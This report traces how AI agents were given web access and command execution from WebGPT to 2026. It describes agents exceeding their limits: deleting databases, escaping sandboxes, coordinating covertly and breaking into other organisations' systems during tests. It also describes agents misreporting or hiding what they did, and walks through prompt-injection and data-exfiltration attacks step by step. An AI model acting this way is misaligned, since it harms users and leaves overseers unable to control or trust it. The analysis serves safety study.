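WebGPT was a version of the language model GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web. GPT-3 often made things up, and people can check an answer more easily if it quotes its sources. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes the model's text-only browser. At each step the model received a written summary containing the question and part of the current page, and it had to reply with one of a few commands. It could search Microsoft's Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, or quote a passage. Any other output did nothing. After at most 100 actions, it wrote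 an answer from the passages it had collected. In 56% of comparisons, people preferred the best version's answer to one written by a human using the same browser.

Nakano and colleagues thought the risk of the model doing harm through its browser was "very low", partly because it could only search and follow existing links, so it couldn't directly edit Wikipedia, for example. They wrote that a model with access to web forms might edit an article to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer, and that rewarding convincing answers in training would probably reinforce this behavior. They also thought the model was far too weak to use its limited access to gain broader access.

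OpenAI made similar points in its announcement, but admitted that even following a link can have side effects. Some badly designed websites delete a file or log someone out when a program opens a certain link. OpenAI judged the model's abilities to be limited based on its experience with GPT-3, which had no browser. This was fair, because experience with a text-only model can show that it isn't capable enough to do much damage on the web, even though it can't show what the model would do there.

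Nakano and colleagues expected this reassurance to be temporary. They wrote that the burden of proof for giving models web access, even during training, should rise as models become more capable. They also suggested tripwire tests, which give a model an opportunity to misbehave and alert people if it does.

### Was WebGPT a bad precedent?

Many people who worried about advanced AI had assumed that developers would keep it off the internet, and some of them were dismayed when OpenAI trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3, to act on the live web. They objected that side effects there can be permanent and hard to supervise, and that other companies would copy OpenAI with stronger models. Most of them didn't think GPT-3 itself was dangerous.

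Jacob Hilton, who co-led the project, replied in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*. He argued that the more capable an AI is, the less access it needs to cause harm. Isolation would therefore have to be very strict to make a meaningful difference, which would make research much more expensive. He also thought that early experiments would reveal problems while the stakes were low and give organisations practice at assessing them. But he said people should think carefully before training models on tasks that require real side effects in the world.

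Hilton's argument about strict isolation is weaker than the argument for learning early. A partial restriction can help a lot, and the WebGPT paper relied on one when it noted that the model couldn't fill in forms. The argument for learning early depends on developers slowing down when they learn something bad.

The critics also overstated how much WebGPT learned by trial and error. Nakano and colleagues mainly evaluated versions that learned by imitating people, with a second model picking the best of up to 64 answers. They also tried rewarding the model for good answers found in the live browser, but this added little. OpenAI did not set the precedent alone, either. Several months before WebGPT, Facebook had published a chatbot that received results from a search engine, though it couldn't choose links to follow.

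### From reading to buying

"Internet access" covers several permissions with quite different dangers:

| Permission | What the model can do | What can newly go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read stored pages | Use copies that a search engine saved earlier | Strangers can plant false or malicious text |
| Query live sites | Request a page from its owner's server | The request can carry private data to that server |
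| Log in | See and use the user's accounts | Private messages and records come within reach |
| Post | Send emails, publish comments, submit forms | Mistakes affect other people |
| Buy | Spend the user's money | The user may not get it back |

WebGPT could query live sites but couldn't log in, post or make purchases, so using it without trouble was no evidence that a model could do those things safely.

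### Bing's conversation limits

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023, a day after Google announced its own chatbot, Bard. The Bing chatbot summarised search results and answered follow-up questions. Microsoft (2023) said it had worked with OpenAI's GPT-4 for months before its public release, so the chatbot was not a last-minute reaction to Google, although the launch date may have been.

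Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that 71% of ratings on Bing's answers were positive after a week of testing with users in more than 169 countries. It also said that in conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or people could provoke it into a tone that Microsoft hadn't intended. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) described more serious problems, reporting that researchers and journalists had got the chatbot to become "emotional" and to reveal internal information.

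On February 17 Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, where a turn is one question and one reply, and limited each user to 50 turns a day. The precaution was cheap. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. Even so, Microsoft began loosening it the following Tuesday:

| 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day | Reason or explanation at the time |
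|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | 5 | 50 | Long conversations confused the model |
| February 21 | 6 | 60 | Users wanted longer conversations |
| February 24 | 6 | 100 | Part of a larger update |
| March 4 | 8 | 100 | A technical repair seemed to be working |
| March 7 | 8 | 120 | None given |
| March 8 | 10 | 120 | Progress with quality |
| March 13 | 15 | 150 | None with the announcement |
| March 25 | 20 | 200 | Microsoft had tested it over a weekend |
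| June 1 | 30 | 300 | None with the announcement |

Microsoft's executives announced most of these changes on Twitter. Neowin (2023) reported the increase to 15 turns, Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) the increase to 20, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023) the final increase, to 30.

Microsoft loosened some of its limits on Bing Chat after fixing a real problem. According to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*, a new tagging system helped the model tell the user's words apart from search results and its own earlier replies. This addressed the confusion that Microsoft had blamed for the outbursts. Microsoft also had a reason to experiment in public, explaining in *The new Bing and Edge - Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* that its internal testing wouldn't typically have produced such long and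 intricate conversations.

Microsoft gave vaguer reasons, or none, for other increases. On March 7, Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns as Microsoft continues to expand its limits* reported that the company had quietly raised the daily limit to 120. The next day, Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, cited steady engineering progress as grounds for "confidence to expand the testing", according to Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023). Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023) reported that when the session limit reached 20, Michael Schechter, another executive, said Microsoft had tested the increase over a weekend.

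Microsoft took 24 days to allow 15-turn conversations again, the length at which it had said the trouble began, and another 12 days to allow longer ones. It didn't report in any of its announcements how often long conversations went wrong before and after the repair, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the repair had worked or people had stopped provoking the chatbot.

A lack of recent trouble may have encouraged Microsoft to move this fast, but the company mainly cited user demand and technical progress. The stakes were low because the limit mainly guarded against strange or upsetting conversations, which users could end, and Microsoft could restore the limit as quickly as it had raised it. Raising the limit in small steps and checking the results after each was a reasonable way to find out what the system could handle.

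A good record with longer conversations was much weaker evidence that the web connection was safe. In the same month that Microsoft introduced the limit, the security researcher Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that text hidden in a web page could take over the Bing chatbot and make it try to extract personal information from the user. An ordinary 20-turn conversation that went well would not reveal that weakness, and longer conversations, if anything, gave the attack more time to work.

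### Plugins and browsing in ChatGPT

OpenAI was planning to connect ChatGPT to the web before ChatGPT had a track record. On November 30, 2022, the day the chatbot launched, MIT Technology Review (2022) reported that John Schulman, one of the researchers behind WebGPT, thought OpenAI might give it WebGPT's ability to look things up within months.

In March 2023, OpenAI announced plugins, which let ChatGPT use outside services. Willison (2023), who had written earlier that month that ChatGPT couldn't access the internet, noticed the change at once. OpenAI's own browsing plugin could only fetch pages, which was much the same restriction as WebGPT's. The company left out transactions such as submitting forms because they created more safety problems.

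The browsing plugin could only read, but a user could have it in the same product as plugins from other companies that did more, such as a Zapier plugin that could send email. OpenAI knew this was risky because its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could help attackers carry out prompt injection and send fraudulent emails. It added safeguards and started with a small number of users. The tests had mostly shown that the danger was real, so OpenAI was largely accepting some risk knowingly in exchange for a more useful product.

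Competition probably affected the timing of OpenAI's plugin announcement. Google had opened Bard to the public two days earlier, and Microsoft was already offering a web-connected chatbot based on OpenAI's model. But OpenAI couldn't have prepared plugins with a dozen partners in two days, so Bard's release can't explain why OpenAI built them.

OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying users web browsing in May 2023. It switched the feature off in July because users could get it to display the full text of paywalled pages. OpenAI restored browsing in late September, with a way for websites to block it. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI did not publish a blog post about the feature's return.

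The pause shows that a developer can withdraw internet access after a problem and restore it after a fix. This fix protected publishers, but it did not address malicious instructions in pages on sites that allowed ChatGPT to visit.

### Why reading and sending are a dangerous combination

A model that only reads the web can still mislead people. In March 2023 Willison quoted the journalist James Vincent's account of asking Bing's chatbot whether Google had shut down Bard. The chatbot answered yes and cited a news article about a tweet in which Bard had given the same wrong answer, based on a joke in an online comment. The only consequence was that the user got a wrong answer.

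Prompt injection becomes more serious when an agent can reach private information, reads text written by strangers, and has a way to send data out. Willison later named this combination the "lethal trifecta". An attack on such an agent might go like this:

1. An attacker hides an instruction in a product review.
2. A user asks the agent to compare some products, and it opens the review.
3. The agent follows the instruction and looks up the user's address and recent orders in their email.
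4. It requests a page from the attacker's website, with this information in the web address.

Removing any part of the combination prevents this kind of theft. WebGPT read strangers' text and could send requests, but it had no access to anyone's email, so allowing it only to search and follow links was a good precaution. OpenAI kept the same rule in ChatGPT, where it gave much less protection because a user may have pasted in a contract or a medical letter.

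Developers can also overlook a way of sending data out. In December 2023, Willison (2023) described a long-standing leak in ChatGPT. An attacker could use text to instruct the model to display an image from the attacker's server, with private information in the image's address. The user's browser would then send the information when it loaded the image, even though the chatbot probably did not seem able to send messages. OpenAI began to check such addresses before displaying images, but Willison considered this only the beginning of a fix.

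An attacker can also cause harm without stealing data. An agent with a payment card can waste money on the attacker's instructions, and an agent with access to a social media account can post something defamatory. For such actions, the attacker only needs the agent to read a page containing the instructions.

### Browser agents

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. It could use sites where the user had logged in, fill in forms, and go as far as checkout. OpenAI designed it to hand control to the user for passwords and payment details, and to ask for confirmation before placing an order or sending an email. OpenAI reported that in 31 test scenarios, prompt injection succeeded 62% of the time against the model without protections and 23% of the time against the final version. A separate monitor was supposed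 to stop many of the remaining attacks.

In July OpenAI combined Operator with its research tool to make ChatGPT agent. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality* traces the project to research OpenAI published in 2017, when agents were much worse than people at using websites. OpenAI had wanted to build this for years, so the idea didn't depend on a safety record.

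OpenAI also trained the new agent in a way that was closer to what WebGPT's critics had feared. Casey Chu, a member of the team, said they gave the model its tools, locked it "in a room" and let it experiment. The training rewarded good final results and ran on hundreds of thousands of virtual machines. Chu's description suggests that much of the training happened in isolation, so it may not have crossed Hilton's line. But the finished product was meant for tasks with real side effects. OpenAI sensibly advised people not to use it for critical tasks, but left each user to decide which tasks were critical.

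Anthropic's browser agent is a better example of widening access in response to safety evidence. When the company released Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it limited the trial to 1,000 customers, blocked some kinds of sites, such as financial services, and required the agent to get users' permission before buying or posting anything. In 123 test cases, its safeguards had reduced the success rate of prompt injection from 23.6% to 11.2%. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to get that rate much closer to zero before releasing the agent more widely. In November, after reporting a rate of about 1% for a newer model with better safeguards, it opened the agent to all customers on its most expensive individual plan.

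Anthropic also faced competition. Perplexity had released a browser with a built-in agent in July, the same month ChatGPT agent came out, and Anthropic itself described browser-using AI as inevitable. This may explain why Anthropic started the trial with an 11.2% failure rate instead of waiting, but not why it kept the trial small for three months.

### Codex gets a connection

OpenAI launched Codex, an agent that writes software, on May 16, 2025. Codex worked in a sandbox on OpenAI's computers. The sandbox could download the software it needed during setup, but OpenAI disabled the internet connection once the agent started its task. If someone had hidden an instruction in the code, the agent might have followed it, but it couldn't have sent the code to an outside website.

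On June 3, eighteen days later, OpenAI let users turn the connection on. It stayed off by default, and users could restrict it to a list of approved sites and to requests that only fetch data. In its instructions, the company warned of prompt injection, stolen code and malicious downloads. One example was a bug report containing a command that would send a recent code change to an outside server. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told users that there were "complex tradeoffs" and that they should read about the risks.

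OpenAI gave Codex internet access because programmers wanted it to install packages and run tests that depend on other websites. GitHub and Google had also released or opened up similar agents within days of Codex's launch, so OpenAI had a commercial reason not to wait. OpenAI didn't claim that the danger had fallen. Codex had been available for only eighteen days, with no connection to misuse, so a good record can't have justified the change.

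This was a knowing tradeoff, and a fairly careful one, because people who didn't want the risk could avoid it by doing nothing. But the person who turns on the connection may not be the one who is harmed. A programmer gets the convenience, while customers whose data is in the code bear some of the risk. Leaving the connection off also works only if the sandbox blocks access, which it did not always do in 2026.

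### Has the burden of proof risen?

Nakano and colleagues thought that developers should need stronger evidence of safety as models improved. Developers do now publish more of it. WebGPT's case for live web access took up three paragraphs of argument, while later products came with measured attack rates. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but they give a rough idea of the problem:

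| Date | Agent | Safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Operator | Final model, without the separate monitor | 23% |
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome | Yes | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser | Yes | About 1% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, programming | None | 0%, even after 200 attempts |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer's screen | None | 17.8% at the first attempt, 78.6% within 200 |
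| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, using a computer's screen | Yes | 57.1% within 200 attempts |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, but the figures still show that a customer can learn little from a single success rate. The model resisted every attack when it was used for programming, but attacks usually succeeded eventually when it operated a desktop. A company that had used it for programming without incident could not have concluded from that record that it was safe to let the model operate employees' desktops.

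Attackers can keep trying, so the success rate over repeated attempts matters. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was lower, which suggests that some test scenarios were hard to attack however often the attacker tried, while others were easy. An attacker who can choose among many targets will look for the easy ones.

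Even at the 1% success rate, 1,000 attacks would succeed in a year if agents opened 100,000 pages with hidden instructions. Whether this is tolerable depends mainly on the agents' permissions, since a thousand emptied bank accounts would be far more serious than a thousand bad restaurant recommendations.

Developers have been much less clear about what result would make them withhold access. OpenAI released Operator with a 23% success rate on its test and did not say what rate would have been too high. Anthropic did set a condition, "much closer to zero", and made real progress towards it before expanding the trial, but it never gave a number. Without one, a developer can treat almost any improvement as enough.

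## What happened when models were allowed to run commands?

OpenAI announced ChatGPT's code interpreter and plugins together in March 2023. The interpreter let the chatbot write and run programs to analyse data, edit files or draw charts. Subscribers got it in July, according to Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’* (2023). The Decoder explained that the programs ran in a sandbox with no internet access and a cap on computing resources. A bad command could ruin an uploaded copy of a file, but not the original on the user's computer.

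OpenAI described the gradual release of its plugins as iterative deployment, but it could learn little from a closed sandbox about what a model would do on a real machine.

That spring, hobbyists began using a free program called Auto-GPT, which ran OpenAI's models in a loop. It prompted the model for an action, carried the action out, gave the model the result and prompted it for the next one. According to Auto-GPT's instructions, users could approve one action at a time or type a number to approve that many in advance. They could also switch on a "continuous mode" that needed no approval, which the documentation called "potentially dangerous" and "NOT recommended".

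So by 2023, anyone with a little technical skill could let a model act unsupervised on their own computer. A good safety record can't explain this, because there had been no time to build one. Companies widened access more slowly:

| Date | System | What it could do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | ChatGPT's code interpreter | Run programs on uploaded files | A closed sandbox |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's computer use | Operate ordinary software through the screen | Precautions that Anthropic advised developers to take |
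| February 2025 | Claude Code | Edit files and run commands on the user's computer | A person approves each change and command |
| October 2025 | Claude Code with an optional sandbox | The same, with far fewer prompts | Barriers around files and the network |
| March 2026 | Claude Code's auto mode, for customers who chose it | The same, for hours at a time | An automated check of risky actions |
| August 2026 | Auto mode by default on several plans | The same | The same |

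### Anthropic's argument for starting early

Computer use let Claude 3.5 Sonnet operate a computer by looking at screenshots, moving the cursor, clicking and typing. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reported that it completed 14.9% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test that uses ordinary software. The next best model completed 7.7%, and people usually complete 70–75%. While Anthropic was filming a demonstration, the model accidentally stopped a screen recording and lost all the footage. In another demonstration, it stopped working on a programming task and looked at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

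Anthropic thought this weakness was a reason to release the feature. Its safety framework sorts models into AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. The new model was at Level 2, which required nothing beyond the company's existing measures. Anthropic expected later models to need Level 3 or 4 safeguards because they would pose catastrophic risks, and computer use might make those risks worse. It thought it was probably better to face the problems early, with a weak model, than to add computer use for the first time to a dangerous one.

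Like Hilton's defence of WebGPT, this argument relies on finding problems while the stakes are low. But Anthropic compared releasing computer use now with releasing it later, and did not consider never releasing it. The argument also depends on weak models having roughly the same problems as strong ones.

### Permission prompts and tired reviewers

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but needed the user's approval for almost anything else. Anthropic thought this would work because most users were programmers who could judge what a command would do. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, approval fatigue appeared within weeks, and users approved about 93% of prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

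In an experiment by Anthropic, paid testers approved most of the plainly dangerous commands they were shown. This is better evidence of carelessness than the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests, since a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of the commands were fine. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. That suggests they read plans more closely, though people also reject plans because they would prefer a different design.

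People understandably stop reading the prompts. Suppose a programmer gets 100 prompts a day, reading each one properly takes 20 seconds, and one in 500 is dangerous. Careful review takes about half an hour a day and catches one dangerous command a week. Clicking "approve" without reading is right 499 times out of 500, and even a wrong approval may do no visible harm. The prompts also interrupt other work. Each time nothing goes wrong, approving without reading becomes a little easier, so the habit can form in an afternoon.

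Frequent approval prompts can be worse than rare ones, even though they cover more actions. They also make programmers feel that someone is checking the agent, which may discourage them from setting up better protection.

Many users have removed the permission prompts altogether. As of June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule to approve certain commands automatically, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules approve any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks.

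This resembles the drift Rasmussen described in industrial work, where people gradually find easier ways to do their jobs. Practice changed during these months even though Anthropic's default stayed the same.

### What experienced users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's supervision of Claude Code changes as they gain experience with it. Among users who signed up after September 19, 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of their interactive sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

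Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users are moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

This is probably right for many of them, but an interruption is a weaker safeguard than an approval. A command can delete a folder before anyone has time to react. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

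The figures also don't prove that experience makes people more trusting. People who reach 750 sessions may have wanted more automation from the start, and more cautious users may have quit earlier. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the change may come from people finding the setting they prefer.

If experience does cause the change, whether it is learning or an erosion of caution depends on what the user then trusts the agent with. Someone who has watched an agent for 750 sessions knows a lot about its everyday mistakes. But by the 3/*n* rule, 750 sessions without a disaster are consistent with one disaster in every 250, or about one every two months at four sessions a day. This experience is a good reason to trust the agent with files the user can restore, but not with the only copy of a company's database.

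Anthropic's data from its own staff is more reassuring. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Staff may have stepped in less because the agent needed less help. Among outside users, though, the longest one in a thousand turns grew steadily between October and January, from under 25 minutes to over 45, instead of jumping when a new model came out. That suggests growing trust or ambition played a part, as well as better models.

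The company also took a random sample of 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. It used Claude to classify them, and estimated that 73% had some human involvement and 0.8% (about 8,000) were irreversible, although some of those may have been simulations. People were involved in 67% of actions in complex tasks, compared with 87% in the simplest ones, presumably because a person can't easily approve every step of a long job.

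### Limiting what the agent can reach

In October 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Code an optional sandbox that lets the agent change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved servers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why the sandbox needs both restrictions. Without the network restriction, a hijacked agent could send a user's passwords to an attacker. Without the file restriction, it could change parts of the system to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

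Inside the sandbox, the agent mostly works without asking permission, which cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's own use. A programmer who used to see 100 prompts a day would see 16, mostly requests to go outside the sandbox, which are more likely to deserve attention.

A sandbox enforces the same limits no matter how many commands an agent runs or what the user intended. In a planned exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions, and the colleague pasted it into Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction to read the colleague's cloud passwords and send them to an outside address. When Anthropic repeated the test 25 times, the agent sent the passwords 24 times. A safeguard that checks whether the user wanted an action would probably have allowed this one, because the user had entered the instruction.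 A sandbox that blocked the outside address would have stopped it.

Sandboxes hinder work that needs outside access, and Claude Code's is off by default. *The AI Safety Paradox*, an essay by a programmer, criticizes that default. It also argues that people trust agents more the longer they use them, while the damage an agent could do grows with its abilities and connections.

### Replacing the reviewer

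Anthropic's other answer to approval fatigue was auto mode. It first offered this to customers on its Team plans, whose administrators had to approve it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. Most harmless actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project, go ahead without review. A second model checks the rest:

1. It sees the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.
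2. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. In a test on 10,000 real actions, this step alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the model reasons about the action at more length. This reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4%.
4. If it still objects, the agent has to find another way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

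The extra reasoning has a drawback. Anthropic tested the system on 52 real cases of agents overstepping what a user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few examples, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

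Anthropic admits that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, but it is a large improvement for someone who has turned off the prompts. Most users are probably somewhere in between, and whether auto mode is an improvement for them depends on how carefully they would have read the prompts.

The company also compared the two methods in real use by having a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This only modestly supports the change. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Both figures also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often such harm occurs in ordinary ones.

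On October 22 Anthropic announced that it would make automated checks the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. The case for these checks is strongest where users aren't programmers, because someone who can't read a command is unlikely to spot a dangerous one, even when paying attention. These users also can't easily tell when the automated check has made a mistake, so they depend more on limits on what the agent can access.

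### Deleted data

The best-known loss happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business community for software companies. He was building an app with an agent from the software company Replit. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page records that the agent reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the earlier version, but he recovered the data manually.

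When Lemkin asked why this had happened, the agent answered that it had "panicked instead of thinking", Tom's Hardware reported. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what caused its behaviour. A more useful explanation is that the code freeze was only an instruction, so the agent was still technically able to delete the database.

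Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its system for restoring earlier versions, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. These were sensible repairs, but software companies had been separating test data from live data long before they had AI agents, so Replit could have taken the main precaution before the failure.

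Anthropic has had accidents of its own. Its internal log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a program) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change a live database. Anthropic used the log to decide what auto mode should block.

Anthropic has since described three incidents that auto mode prevented inside the company. In one, an agent tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of a computing cluster, which would have destroyed training work in progress on hundreds of chips. The incidents are good evidence that the check is useful, and also evidence that agents at Anthropic still attempt such actions. If the check misses 17% of overreaching actions, about one gets through for every five it stops.

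### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, a free personal assistant that became popular in early 2026, gives a model much broader access than a typical programming agent has. It connects a model of the user's choice to messaging apps, keeps a memory between conversations and can act on a schedule. By default, it prompts the model every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs doing. On a personal computer, it can normally reach all the user's files, saved passwords and services.

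In *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues tested OpenClaw agents on isolated virtual machines. They gave the agents email accounts, a chat server and unrestricted use of the command line, then invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. The researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, revealed sensitive information, and sometimes reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't.

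In one case, a researcher asked someone else's agent to keep a made-up password secret. The agent revealed that a secret existed, so she asked it to delete the email containing the password. It had no tool for deleting emails, and after some searching it suggested resetting the whole email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when the agent asked her to confirm. The agent then ran the reset and lost access to its mail.

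The agent asked for permission twice, but it asked the wrong person. Its owner would probably have pointed out that losing the mailbox was far worse than letting him see a secret. A permission prompt protects people only if it reaches someone who would suffer from the mistake, or at least someone with authority over the thing at risk.

*Agents of Chaos* shows that such failures are possible, but Shapira and colleagues state that they weren't trying to estimate how common the failures are. Their setup was also unusually exposed because they ignored OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent, and gave the agents more freedom than the default settings do. On the other hand, the agents rarely acted on their own initiative and kept asking for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to work independently.

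### Counting incidents

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, keeps a list of cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. A June 2026 version of the list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, had 44 cases. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and did something to hide this, and in 5, the concealment could have fooled a user who looked closely.

None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, if an agent had erased its traces, the incident would have been less likely to reach the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed much more severe incidents or chosen not to report them.

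The list depends heavily on who was looking and what they chose to publish:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety reports on three models | 21 |
| METR's own tests | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies that shared a case anonymously | 2 |

Nearly half of the cases listed come from Anthropic's publications. This may only mean that Anthropic publishes more detail than its competitors, and a company could appear less often on such a list by publishing less. METR also picked out the most interesting cases from the more than 100 cheating solutions it found in its own tests.

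Neither METR's list nor *Agents of Chaos* gives an accident rate, because neither counts how often agents did similar work without trouble. Without that number, it is impossible to tell whether agents are becoming safer. Use has been growing quickly, and Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with signs of agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. If reported accidents also doubled over that period, each hour of use might be no more dangerous than before.

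### Did starting early help?

Anthropic learned a good deal from giving its models access to computers. Approval fatigue led it to build the sandbox and then auto mode. Outsiders also found several ordinary software flaws. In one, Claude Code read a project's settings file before asking the user whether to trust the project, so a command that an attacker had put in the file would run before the user had agreed to anything. In another, Anthropic's agent for office work was allowed to contact Anthropic's own servers, and an attacker could use that permission to upload a victim's files to the attacker's account. The company could have made these mistakes with a model of any strength, so it was better to find them early.

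However, models did not stay weak for long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards in May 2025, seven months after it released computer use. Reports of the settings-file flaw and similar flaws came out between mid-2025 and January 2026, and the password exercise took place in February 2026. Much of what was learned therefore came from models that Anthropic already considered more dangerous.

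Anthropic writes that weaker models tend to misread a situation and make obvious mistakes, while stronger ones make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected ways around a restriction. It has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a job, and work out which test they were taking in order to decrypt the answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of its test tasks, so it could hardly have revealed these problems, and its accidents with a screen recorder gave little warning of them.

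Models kept their permission to run commands as they improved, and they were given more access. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have "rejected out of hand" giving Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, but that such access was now routine. It explained that better safeguards and training had made failures less likely, although a failure could now do more damage. The company would also now lose more by going without the agents' work. It thought the benefits justified the risk as long as it could limit the damage.

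Anthropic's decision to expand its agents' access was partly learning and partly a deliberate trade-off. The company kept a log of the agents' accidents, so complacency from a clean record doesn't explain the decision. Risk compensation fits better, because the company built new safeguards and used them to justify giving the agents more to do. Anthropic's account doesn't give enough numbers to tell whether the total risk went up or down.

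In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because of the damage it might do. It expected to release similar models more broadly as safeguards improved and defenders strengthened important systems. Withholding a model doesn't remove the danger inside the company, because staff still have to test it. In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during such tests.

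## Were warnings passed over before the breaches of 2026?

In late May 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent leaving messages for other agents, and saw agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. In June, staff traced a security alert to the same activity and let the test continue. So OpenAI passed over warnings, though it is harder to say whether its caution had eroded.

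During the break-in, the agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI wanted to know the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests and relied on a sandbox. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a package server, an internal service that fetches programs from outside. The agents shared this server, and many of them shared a password. Their isolation from both the internet and each other therefore depended on the server.

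### Two months of signals

The trouble started in training. On May 8, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files that it couldn't open without internet access. OpenAI hadn't intended to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to reach the internet through the package server, but failed. Four days later another agent, which needed a different file, left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes what followed:

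| 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | Left the first message for other agents | No recorded response |
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the package server | Around this time, an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| June 26 | Took administrator's control of the server | No recorded response that day |
| June 27 | Searched OpenAI's research network | A monitor raised an alert; on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test needn't stop |
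| July 4–6 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Staff discovered the takeover, shut the server down and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | – | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No recorded response |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | No recorded response from OpenAI |
| July 16–17 | – | Hugging Face disclosed a security incident; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
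| July 19–20 | Took control of part of OpenAI's research systems | A monitor raised an alert; OpenAI stopped the test and connected its agents to the Hugging Face incident |

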